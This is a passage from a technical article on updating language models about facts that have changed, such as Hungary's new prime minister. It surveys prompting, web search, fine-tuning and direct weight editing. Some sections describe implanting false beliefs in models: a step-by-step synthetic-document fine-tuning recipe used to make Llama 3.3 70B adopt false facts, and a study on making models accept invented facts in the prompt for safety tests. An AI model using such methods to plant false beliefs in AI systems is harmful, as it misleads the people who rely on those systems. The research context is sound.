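| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Most of the targets are also far from any year a user would state. A developer in 2026 needs to move a model forward by one to three years, not back to 1900. In the two fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-1B, the year implied by the verbs stayed between 2019 and 2030, and nearly all the targets were outside that range. When the target was 2029, the verbs implied 2029. A small correction may therefore work better than the headline figure suggests, although a target of 2041 moved the verbs only to 2024.

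The year implied by a model's verb tenses probably differs from the year it names when asked because the model learns the two at different stages. Its use of tense comes from the original training text, and the researchers could change its choice of tense by altering a single direction in its internal vectors. The year it names comes mostly from assistant training. Before that training, OLMo2-1B's answers to the ten prompts had a standard deviation of 15 years, and afterwards it answered 2023 every time. Editing the weights to change the verbs brought the implied year to within six years of each of eight targets, but the model still named 2022 or 2023 when asked.

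It isn't clear which of the two years, if either, affects who a model names as prime minister. The researchers tried to infer the current year from what models say about events and from what they say about current facts, but neither attempt gave a clear result. A model that correctly gives the year as 2026 may still answer "Orbán", so a tester should ask who holds the office as well as what the date is.

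### Stating the fact

If the prompt gives Péter Magyar as prime minister but the model's weights favour Orbán, the prompt and the model's stored knowledge disagree, which is called a context conflict. The model should usually follow the prompt on facts that change, since it is plausible that a politician has a new office. It should be more careful when the prompt contradicts a fact that doesn't change, such as his birthplace, because the prompt is then probably wrong.

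Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, tested whether models make this distinction. They collected 2,380 Wikidata facts that changed during 2025, such as a baseball player's team, and a similar number of stable ones, such as birthplaces. Models read a short paragraph before answering a question about each fact. The paragraph gave the new answer for changed facts and a false answer for stable ones. The prompt told the models to evaluate the paragraph critically and decide whether to rely on it.

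The table shows how often six reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, gave the answer stated in the paragraph. The researchers then added a line giving today's date and the model's training cutoff, and finally an instruction to consider whether the answer changes over time.

| Model | New answer: paragraph only | New answer: dates added | New answer: dates and instruction added | False answer about a stable fact: paragraph only |
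|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 82.2% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5% | 81.8% | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 63.8% | 71.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 57.8% |

Without a paragraph, no model whose results the paper lists got more than 12% of the changed facts right, so a single paragraph made a large difference. This is more encouraging than DynamicQA's finding that passages had less effect on changing facts than on static ones. But the same models accepted false paragraphs about birthplaces roughly as often, so their acceptance of the new facts doesn't show that they can tell true paragraphs from false ones.

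Stating the date and cutoff raised the share of correct answers about changed facts in five of the six models, by 3 to 12 percentage points. The further instruction helped both GPT-OSS models but made the DeepSeek model and OLMo worse. According to the paper's abstract, prompting models to think about change doesn't improve accuracy. That fits the results for stable facts, but GPT-OSS-20B gained 20 points on the changed ones. A line with the date and cutoff is short enough to include wherever a model has to read recent documents.

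Wallat and colleagues also had another model judge the written reasoning of Qwen-3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that small models rarely notice the conflict, while large ones notice it but fail to act on it, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. On changed facts, Qwen noted a conflict in 10% of its reasoning and GPT-OSS-120B in 20%, so neither did so reliably. GPT-OSS-120B recognised in 91% of cases that the fact was of a kind that changes, and used this to settle the matter in 63%. Its failure to act is much clearer for stable facts, where it considered whether the fact could change in 79% of cases but used the conclusion in only 3.5%. Two models from different developers are also too few to attribute the difference to size.

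### Using the stated fact

A model that repeats a new fact may still fail to use it. In *文脈内知識は LLMの信念体系に整合的に統合されるか？*, a Japanese paper that has not been peer reviewed, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) examine whether models integrate facts from the prompt consistently with what they already hold. Their test, TempRIPPLE, has 1,680 facts about things that change and 35,198 related facts. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o-mini, one-sentence updates such as "The most recent US president is Donald Trump" and asked four-option multiple-choice questions.

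With the update in the prompt, the models answered questions about the new fact correctly 96% to 99% of the time. On questions one step away, such as who the most recent president's spouse is, accuracy was 80% to 84%, compared with 51% to 59% without the update. Failure to apply the update explains only part of the remaining gap, because a model can't name the spouse if it has never stored her name. This is a serious problem for recent changes, since a model may accept that Magyar is prime minister but know too little about him to answer anything else.

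The update also lowered accuracy on earlier answers, such as who the previous president was, by 1 to 3 points, although it didn't include any information about them. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four models. Accuracy on facts related to the earlier answers fell by 2 to 3 points in three models and by 8 in the fourth. A prompt containing only "Péter Magyar is prime minister of Hungary" could therefore make a model slightly worse on questions about Orbán's years in office. Adding that Orbán held the post from 2010 until 9 May 2026 might prevent this, but Niwa and colleagues didn't test such wording.

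*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests longer chains of facts. Its 500 questions, written from Wikidata, depend on an average of four facts each. One asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. The researchers first asked each model about every fact separately, ten times, and counted a fact as missing if the correct answer wasn't the most common reply. They then asked the full question with the missing facts added after it. A response passed only if the final answer was right and the reasoning included every necessary fact.

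| Model | No facts added | Its own missing facts added | Missing facts from all 500 questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

Putting the right few facts in the prompt worked very well for three of these models. Llama barely improved, which is odd because models of similar size in TempRIPPLE almost always answered in line with a stated fact. The prompt format may not have suited Llama.

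Feng and colleagues emphasise that supplying correct facts can make models perform worse than supplying none. This happened on the study's coding and mathematics problems and with prompts that pooled facts for many questions, but not on the Wikipedia questions when the prompt contained only the facts a question needed. The pooled prompts are the greater concern for anyone maintaining a system prompt, because a developer who lists every office that has changed hands may find that a small model can no longer pick out the line about Hungary. Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen-3 8B, which fell from 73.6% to 11.2% as the pool grew. OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model, stayed between 77% and 81%.

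A model can also quote a fact stated in its prompt without treating it as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied this for safety tests in which a model has to accept a false description of its situation as true. They put an invented fact inside a tag in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. The model usually used the fact but named the prompt as its source. Only 9% of its answers to simple questions used the fact without mentioning the prompt.

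The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of other invented facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it. The share of answers that used a new fact as if the model knew it rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The method still worked less well than training the model on thousands of documents about the new fact itself. It did worse in every test for facts dated after the training cutoff, which would include a recent change of prime minister.

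For most users, an answer that says "according to the information provided, Péter Magyar is prime minister" is good, and even helpful, because it shows where the name came from. Resistance to contradiction matters more. Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask whether the model was sure and then claim that authoritative sources disagreed. The unmodified model, with only the fact in its prompt, abandoned the fact more often than the models trained to accept it. The facts were false, so abandoning them was often reasonable. But a user who insists that Orbán is still in office might also make the model abandon a correct answer, and many old web pages would seem to support that user.

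### Changing how much the prompt counts

Developers with access to the weights can also increase the prompt's influence at run time without changing the weights. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) describes one such method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), which adjusts the outputs of individual attention heads.

1. Scale the output of each head up or down on a few example prompts, four in the main experiments, and measure how the probability of the desired answer changes.
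2. Keep a small number of heads, such as five, that help or at least do no harm in every type of conflict tested.
3. Run the model on the new question and save the outputs of those heads.
4. Run it again, adding scaled copies of the saved outputs, and take the answer from this second run.

The second run is necessary because a head's effect depends on what earlier layers have done. In Gemma-2b, researchers identified the four heads that pushed the model most strongly towards the prompt's answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. Two of them had the opposite effect when the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph. Adjusting more heads at once could also weaken the effect. In an experiment that tried to bring back the stored answer, adjusting the three best heads raised its probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but adjusting the ten best raised it only to 0.14.

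Li and colleagues report that JuICE outperformed earlier methods across 11 datasets and six models, and that it can favour either the prompt or the stored answer. They tested only small base models from 2024 or earlier. Deciding when to use the method is a larger problem because, as Wallat and colleagues point out, a system that always favours retrieved text will repeat any errors and outdated claims in it. JuICE is therefore better suited to a short list of facts the developer has checked than to pages from the open web.

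### Letting the model search

Search removes the need to know in advance which facts have changed, but only if the model uses it. Within hours of US forces capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity told the user that such claims probably came from misinformation. *Wired* called this expected behaviour for models with training cutoffs.

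The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It gave ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The company was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the software was inconsistent about when it searched. That is the most likely explanation, though far more news coverage was available by 5 January, and one repeated question can't show how often the failure occurs. Perplexity's spokesperson also described an automated decision, telling *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it. CJR notes that the companies do not disclose how their systems decide when to search.

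The question about Maduro mentioned the event, but *BLINDTOCHANGE* covers requests that depend on a change without mentioning it. To ensure a correct response required a search, Phukan and colleagues ran each request three times with search turned off and kept it only if the model recommended the unsuitable person every time. The scores are therefore for difficult cases and don't show the error rate for ordinary requests.

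The median gap between direct and indirect questions was 15 points for people who had left office and 27.5 points for people who had died. At low rather than high reasoning effort, the gaps were 18.7 and 40.5 points. The researchers suggest that models more readily check whether someone still holds an office than whether someone is still alive, because offices change hands routinely.

In the benchmark's Hungary case, Qwen3.7-Max, working at high effort, was asked for European heads of government who had built border barriers and trained as lawyers, for an official working group on border security. It searched for Orbán's law degree and border fence, and retrieved Wikipedia text that gave his term as prime minister as "from 2010 to 2026". The model still recommended him and gave his current status as "Prime Minister since 2010", although it answered correctly when asked directly whether he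 was in office. Because it had already retrieved the evidence, another search would not have helped unless it changed how the model used the result.

More often, the model fails because it doesn't look for the change at all. The researchers sorted the errors using records of every query made through a shared search tool. For people who had died, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, the model had run no relevant search in at least 75% of failures. For people who had left office, a median of half the failures involved no query that directly checked whether the person was still in office.

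Checking directly can fail too, because search engines return old pages. When Claude Opus 4.7 searched for current Indian chief ministers who had once been railway minister, it found an undated West Bengal government page that presented Mamata Banerjee as chief minister, although she had left office on the same day as Orbán.

These errors occurred even though the system prompt for the shared tool gave the current date and the model's cutoff, and included an instruction to search before answering anything that might have changed. Such a prompt can't help if the model doesn't detect that its answer depends on a changing fact. Higher reasoning effort helped mainly because models searched more. GPT-5.4's accuracy on requests affected by a death rose from 35.5% to 94.5%, but at high effort it made a median of 16 queries per request. Phukan and colleagues suggest instructing models to verify the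 facts an answer relies on. They expect this to help but did not test it, and they warn that the number of checks grows quickly because each time a candidate is rejected, its replacement also needs checking.

### When a prompt is enough

Putting the date in the prompt is enough if the model then names Magyar when it answers freely, across several wordings of the question. A higher score for his name in the conflict test is not sufficient evidence that the date works.

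If supplying the date fails, the developer should state the fact itself, with the dates of both terms, provided they control every prompt the model receives and can tell in advance which few facts matter. A chatbot for visitors to Budapest meets both conditions, and one line about the prime minister will probably be enough. When questions can be on any subject but ask directly about current facts, search is better, because no short list will cover them. *BLINDTOCHANGE* alone collected 751 cases of people leaving office between February and June 2026.

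The fact needs to be in the weights when the model must use it without getting it from the prompt or a search. This happens when the developer releases the weights for others to run, when the model works offline, or when it handles requests that nobody will recognize beforehand as related to the fact. Phukan and colleagues argue that even partial knowledge is useful in the last case. For instance, a model trained on reports of an upcoming election might be more likely to check who won. The developer also pays for training once rather than at every request. But training can't cover what happened since the last update, so a model that has to be current still needs search for the most recent changes.

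## Writing the new fact into the weights

A developer who changes the weights has to choose what the model trains on, how much of the network may change, and whether the training directly lowers the probability of the old answer. Most methods only raise the probability of "Péter Magyar" and rely on this to lower the probability of "Viktor Orbán".

Most of them are forms of fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of texts. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is cheaper because it freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

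$$W' = W + BA.$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers. The developer can keep the correction separate and remove it if something goes wrong, or merge it permanently into W.

### Training on one statement

The simplest method is to train the model repeatedly on one question with its new answer until it gives that answer. Preparing the data takes minutes, and the method works well for that exact question. The probabilities of all possible answers to one prompt add up to 1, so if "Magyar" reaches 0.99, "Orbán" can have at most 0.01.

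Another wording of the question has its own probabilities, and these change only as far as the model processes the two wordings alike. Suppose that only Orbán and Magyar are possible answers and that training changes only the last matrix, which turns the final vector into scores. If the two wordings produce vectors *h*_A and *h*_B of length 1, then training on wording A changes the log-odds of Magyar against Orbán under wording B by

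$$\Delta_B = (h_A \cdot h_B)\,\Delta_A.$$

If Orbán starts at a probability of 0.9 under both wordings, the log-odds for Magyar are −2.20. Raising Magyar to 0.99 under wording A increases the log-odds by 6.79, to 4.60. If the dot product of the vectors is 0.2, the log-odds under wording B rise by a fifth as much, 1.36. Magyar's probability there rises from 0.1 to 0.30, so Orbán is still the more likely answer at 0.70. Real fine-tuning changes many layers, so one dot product won't predict the result, but the old answer can persist under other wordings for the same reason.

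In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found this kind of failure in the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. They trained five models on question-and-answer pairs about new facts (September 2024 news and invented people) and updated facts (revised medical guidelines and renamed functions in a software library), then tested each fact in a different form. The table shows the best accuracy of the three OpenAI models at any point in training.

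| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, reworded question | 98% | 66% | 56% |
| Invented people, reworded question | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| Medical guidelines, described patient | 54% | 36% | 30% |
| Renamed functions, writing code | 18% | 6% | 6% |

Across the five models, accuracy averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updates. Google's two Gemini models lowered both averages because they hardly learned even the training questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that updates are harder because the model has to displace what it already knows and apply the change everywhere.

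That may be true, but the tests of updates were also harder. The 37% figure is for reworded questions only, while the medical and coding tests required the model to use the fact. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to use facts about the invented people, for instance, to say whether someone weighs over 150 pounds, fine-tuning barely helped. GPT-4o mini improved from 38% to 45%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse.

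After training, GPT-4o correctly gave 75 as the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, in adults without other conditions. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine, giving the previous guideline's threshold of 60 as the reason.

The models also applied new facts to the wrong dates. After learning that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, a model gave the same figure for 8 September 2030. None of the five models responded correctly to more than 10% of questions with dates changed in this way. A model trained only to answer "Magyar" to "Who is the prime minister of Hungary?" could likewise give that answer when asked about 2020.

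Commercial fine-tuning worked better in later experiments. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on generated conversations that reinforced false facts in many different contexts. The models adopted the facts readily, and the largest did so best. *FineTuneBench* used different models and facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but its narrow training data probably explains much of the earlier failure.

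### Training on varied examples

A developer can use another model to write the same fact in many forms with little extra effort. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared this approach with repetition. They taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

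Repeated-statement training presented the same fact in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 generated examples: rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios in which the fact has a consequence, and contrasts with the ordinary belief it contradicts. The researchers tested both versions of the model on new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the conclusion that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted a reply that stated the fact without answering the question.

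Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy when the models were trained on repeated statements, so they often recited a fact they couldn't use. Training on varied examples reduced the gap to 3 to 4 points. Repeating the statement for 192 training steps instead of 24 gave no consistent improvement on questions that required using the fact. Training on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it still reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the benefit of varied examples didn't come only from including the fact's consequences.

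The main experiment tested what happens when facts arrive one after another, as they do for anyone who keeps a model current.

1. Train a new LoRA correction of rank 16 on one fact.
2. Merge the correction into the weights.
3. Repeat both steps with the next fact, until the model has learned twenty.
4. Ask the finished model about the first nineteen.

With repeated statements throughout, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly, versus 46% with varied examples throughout. On a second set of facts, it answered 2.9% and 36.8% correctly, respectively.

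O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. The model retained 13% when it imitated answers that the copy had written beforehand. It retained 27% or 31%, depending on the loss function, when it wrote its own answers and learned from the copy's probabilities for each next token. Both methods did worse than direct training on varied examples. A penalty that kept the LoRA corrections from overlapping made little difference. Accuracy on questions that used the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it.

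The researchers tested whether retention depends on how the model learned a fact or on what it learned afterwards. They trained the model on one of 24 original facts and then on ten later ones, varying the two stages independently. The table shows strict accuracy on the original facts after the model had trained on all ten later ones.

| Training on the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
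|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varying the training examples for later facts raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 points on average, while varying the examples for the original fact itself lowered retention by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. So even if a developer uses varied examples to teach a model about Magyar, the model can forget that fact when it is later trained on another with less varied examples.

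Training on one repeated sentence also changed the weights more than training on 24 different examples, and larger changes to the weights generally cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so the varied examples may protect earlier facts partly because each update is smaller. Even with varied training, average accuracy on a small set of general questions, covering mathematics, academic subjects and formatting, fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts.

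### What remains of a forgotten fact

The low scores don't mean that later training erased the earlier facts. For each fact, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence, scaled so that 0 was its value in the original model and 1 was its value just after training on that fact. For example, if training raises a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −10 and later updates lower it to −19.3, 69% of the gain remains.

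After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements got every question about an earlier fact wrong in 54 cases, where a case is one fact in one of three runs. The sentences in these cases had kept a median of 69% of their gain. In 69% of the wrong replies, the model gave content from a fact it had learned after the one it was asked about.

The results show that unrelated updates can make a stored fact inaccessible without removing all trace of it. This makes it plausible that Orbán will stay in the weights in the same way after training on Magyar, but the experiment didn't test that. Each of the twenty facts was about something different, so no later fact replaced an earlier one. The model also had no long-established answer about Zorvathine, only a general expectation about metals.

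The 69% also measures only the likelihood of a sentence, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the forgotten answers could be recovered. Some of the gain may come from the style of the sentences, because a model trained on twenty short statements about strange facts may assign a higher likelihood to any such statement. Comparing the trained sentences with similar ones the model had never trained on would show how much of the gain comes from the facts.

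### Training on a corpus of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) uses much more varied training text, with tens of thousands of generated documents that all present the new fact as true. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and study how firmly those facts take hold.

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, including its background and consequences.
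2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. For each type, generate ideas for specific documents, and then the documents themselves.
4. Have the model criticise and revise each draft once.
5. Put a short tag in front of every document and mix 40,000 documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
6. Fine-tune the assistant on the mixture by predicting the next token, as in its original training, but without training it to predict the tag.

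For Hungary, the description could cover the April election, Magyar's oath on 9 May 2026 and Orbán's departure from office. The documents might include a report on an EU summit, a school worksheet on European governments and the minutes of a trade meeting.

Slocum and colleagues started with poor drafts of the documents, which contained inconsistencies, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and revised them in different ways. Making the documents consistent with the description and having them state the fact more directly improved the results substantially. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained on contradictory text prefer newspapers and scientific reports, though here all the documents agreed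 with each other.

More varied training documents help a model use a new fact. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, generating them from more distinct prompts greatly improved answers to questions about the fact's consequences, but had little effect on answers to direct questions. Documents worked better than plain explanatory texts of the same total length. Conversations worked as well as documents, but only if the model was trained on the user's messages too, which standard fine-tuning leaves out.

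Generating the full corpus of about 20 million tokens cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, not including fine-tuning. A change of government probably needs fewer documents. Implanting a false fact usually began to work between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for the more plausible facts, training repeatedly on a small corpus worked almost as well. More plausible facts were also easier to implant, and the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. "Péter Magyar is prime minister" should therefore be far easier to implant than a false law of gravity.

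SDF can also make the model bring up the fact where it doesn't belong. One model, trained on false claims about the approval of the ALS drug Relyvrio, mentioned the drug when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. The web pages and the tag are meant to prevent this. The web pages reinforce the pattern that most text is about other things, and the tag lets the model associate the frequent mentions of Relyvrio with a marker that users never type. Together they removed most, but not all, of the unwanted mentions. Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced these mentions, but the model adopted the fact somewhat less consistently.

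SDF has no step that directly penalises the old answer, so the developer has to cover the old answer in the description used to generate the documents. If the description includes only the fact that Magyar is prime minister, the documents may never explain what happened to Orbán. Adding the dates of both terms allows documents about 2015 to correctly name Orbán and those about late 2026 to name Magyar. Slocum and colleagues mostly implanted falsehoods meant to replace the truth, so their results don't show how well a model would keep the two periods apart.

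### Computing the edit directly

The most common form of knowledge editing calculates a change to a few weight matrices instead of training the model on text about the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat one matrix in a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps one vector, called a key, to another, called a value. The key represents the subject, and the value contains information that later layers use to produce the answer.

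For "The prime minister of Hungary is", ROME proceeds as follows.

1. Run the prompt, with various short texts in front of it, and average the vectors that enter the matrix at the last token of "Hungary". This average is the key, *k*.
2. Search for a value, *v*, that makes the model answer "Péter Magyar" when it replaces the matrix's output at that token.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns *v* for *k*, while changing its output for other keys as little as possible.

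The search uses gradient descent, but the last step has an exact formula:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The difference *v* − *Wk* is what must be added to the current output, *Wk*, to produce the new one, *v*. The matrix C is the average of *kk*ᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it shows the directions in which the keys for other facts mostly lie. Multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from those directions.

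For example, suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix that returns every key unchanged, the key *k* for Hungary is (1, 1), and the value that produces "Magyar" is (1, 3). W outputs (1, 1) for this key, so the update must add (0, 2) to the output. Suppose also that keys from ordinary text mostly lie along the first axis, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with *k* is 1.25. Dividing (0, 2) by 1.25 gives (0, 1.6), so the formula adds nothing to the first row of W and adds 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6) to the second.

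The table compares this edit with two others that produce the same value for Hungary. The key (1, 0) stands for an unrelated fact that should not change.

| Edit | Rows of the new matrix | Output for Hungary, (1, 1) | Output for the unrelated key, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Ignoring C | (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| ROME | (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6) | (1, 3) | (1, 0.4) |
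| AlphaEdit | (1, 0) and (0, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) |

ROME was built for one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, also by Meng and colleagues, writes thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are what the outputs for them lack, the change to a layer is

$$\Delta = R K^\top (C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1},$$

where C₀ is a weighted version of C. The weight sets a compromise, since a larger C₀ protects old facts better but leaves the new values less exact.

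AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues, adds a stricter condition. It multiplies the change by a matrix P that removes every part of it acting on protected keys. If the columns of K₀ are those keys, then PK₀ = 0 and therefore

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

AlphaEdit leaves the output for the unrelated key in the table at exactly (1, 0) because the changes it allows act only on the null space, the directions at right angles to all the protected keys. In a real model, keys from ordinary text extend at least slightly in almost every direction. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions as free if the keys hardly extend in them, which makes the protection only approximate.

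Once a developer has calculated C for a model, each edit takes little computation and requires no corpus. It is less certain how much of the old answer remains. The formula changes what some layers return for one key, but other layers and attention heads can still carry the old association. O'Neill and colleagues report that Holmov and colleagues (2026) could reverse more than 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits that were new to their method by masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights.

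Computed edits are also badly suited to facts with dates. A language model reads from left to right, so in "The prime minister of Hungary in 2020 was", the vector at "Hungary" can't yet reflect the year. The key is therefore the same as in a present-tense question that starts the same way, and the edited matrix returns the value for Magyar, which later layers would have to correct. If the year comes first, as in "In 2020, the prime minister of Hungary was", the key can differ, and the model has a better chance of giving the old answer.

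More complex facts are harder to edit. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences with a subject, an old object and a new one before they could use AlphaEdit. Short sentences such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" lacked the context that linked them, but adding context made the key less distinct. Generating more versions of each sentence didn't consistently help. Replacing one officeholder with another fits this format much better than Slocum and colleagues' detailed stories do. Their poor results therefore suggest more strongly that AlphaEdit would struggle with the wider consequences of the election than with the prime minister's name.

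### Subtracting the old answer first

Some methods deal with the old answer explicitly. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, proposed to weaken it before training on the new one. They call their method F-Learning. To weaken the old answer, they begin by training the model on it:

$$\theta_\Delta = \mathrm{FT}(\theta, K_{\text{old}}) - \theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - \lambda\theta_\Delta, \qquad \theta^* = \mathrm{FT}(\theta', K_{\text{new}}).$$

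Here θ stands for the original weights and FT for fine-tuning on a set of facts. Suppose one weight is 1.00 and training on "Orbán" raises it to 1.20. This increase of 0.20 supports the old answer. With λ at 0.5, the method subtracts half of it from the original weight, giving 0.90, and starts training on "Magyar" from there.

The method requires an additional round of fine-tuning and a list of old answers as well as new ones. Results vary widely between models. Ni and colleagues tested it on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and on CounterFact, which replaces true facts with false ones. The table shows how often models gave the new answer to reworded questions after full fine-tuning, with and without the subtraction.

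| Model and questions | Fine-tuning only | Subtraction first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ZsRE | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 44.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama 7B, ZsRE | 66.7% | 79.5% |
| Llama 7B, CounterFact | 32.0% | 39.8% |
| BLOOM 7B, ZsRE | 43.5% | 43.8% |

The setup favoured the method because Ni and colleagues first trained every model on the old answers three times, which ensured there was something to subtract. An ordinary model has learned its facts from many kinds of text, so a few rounds of question-and-answer training may not reproduce the weight changes that stored them. Ni and colleagues also warn that subtracting the change from full fine-tuning sometimes destroyed a model's basic abilities. Subtracting a LoRA correction usually did less damage, and for Llama 2 on CounterFact it raised the figure to 51.7%.

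Forgetting is also the wrong aim when a fact was once true but no longer is, such as Orbán being prime minister. If the old training examples have no dates, the subtraction may weaken the model's correct answer about who was prime minister in 2020 as well as its outdated answer about who is prime minister today.

### Training on the difference between the answers

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues show in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) that ordinary fine-tuning can make the new answer more likely while the old one keeps a high probability. They argue that the two answers are often similar in meaning, so training on one partly reactivates the other. For example, training a model to answer "Magyar" when asked for the prime minister of Hungary could also make "Orbán" more likely, since both are Hungarian politicians.

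Their method, CoRSA, works on the margin between the two answers to a question *x*:

$$m = \log P(a_{\text{new}} \mid x) - \log P(a_{\text{old}} \mid x).$$

The margin is negative while Orbán leads and positive once Magyar does. CoRSA trains a LoRA correction with the usual loss on the new answer plus direct preference optimisation, with the new answer as the preferred reply and the old one as the rejected reply. The added loss is

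$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(a_{\text{new}} \mid x)}{P_0(a_{\text{new}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(a_{\text{old}} \mid x)}{P_0(a_{\text{old}} \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, P₀ the probability before the update, and β a constant, here 0.1.

Suppose the model initially gives Orbán a probability of 0.6 and Magyar 0.1. One update raises Magyar to 0.4 and lowers Orbán to 0.3, with the rest going to other answers. Another also raises Magyar to 0.4 but leaves Orbán at 0.55. The usual loss is 0.916 for both updates because it depends only on Magyar's probability. The added loss is lower for the first update (0.595) than for the second (0.622), so it favors lowering Orbán's probability.

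A large margin may still disappear when the developer updates other facts. Let γ be the margin after training, Δ the later change to the weights, and κ a limit on how sharply the margin curves nearby. The new answer is sure to stay ahead if

$$\gamma > -\langle \nabla m, \Delta\rangle + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the margin is 3, the first term on the right is 1, and Δ has length 1. With a curvature of 2, the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, which is less than the margin, so the new answer is safe. With a curvature of 6, the right side is 4, which exceeds the margin, so the new answer is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Nobody knows the next update in advance, so CoRSA is designed to increase the margin and reduce the curvature.

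CoRSA uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours regions where small changes to the weights do little harm. At every step, the method first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most. It calculates the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. When the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions, CoRSA also removes the conflicting part of each. Each step needs two passes through the model, and training takes 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

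After one update, Nguyen and colleagues counted how often replies to reworded questions still contained the old answer. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, including those on MQuAKE, a set built around chains of linked facts. The last column shows how often the model gave the new answer on CounterFact.

| Method | Old answer, CounterFact | Old answer, ZsRE | Old answer, MQuAKE | New answer, CounterFact |
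|---|---|---|---|---|
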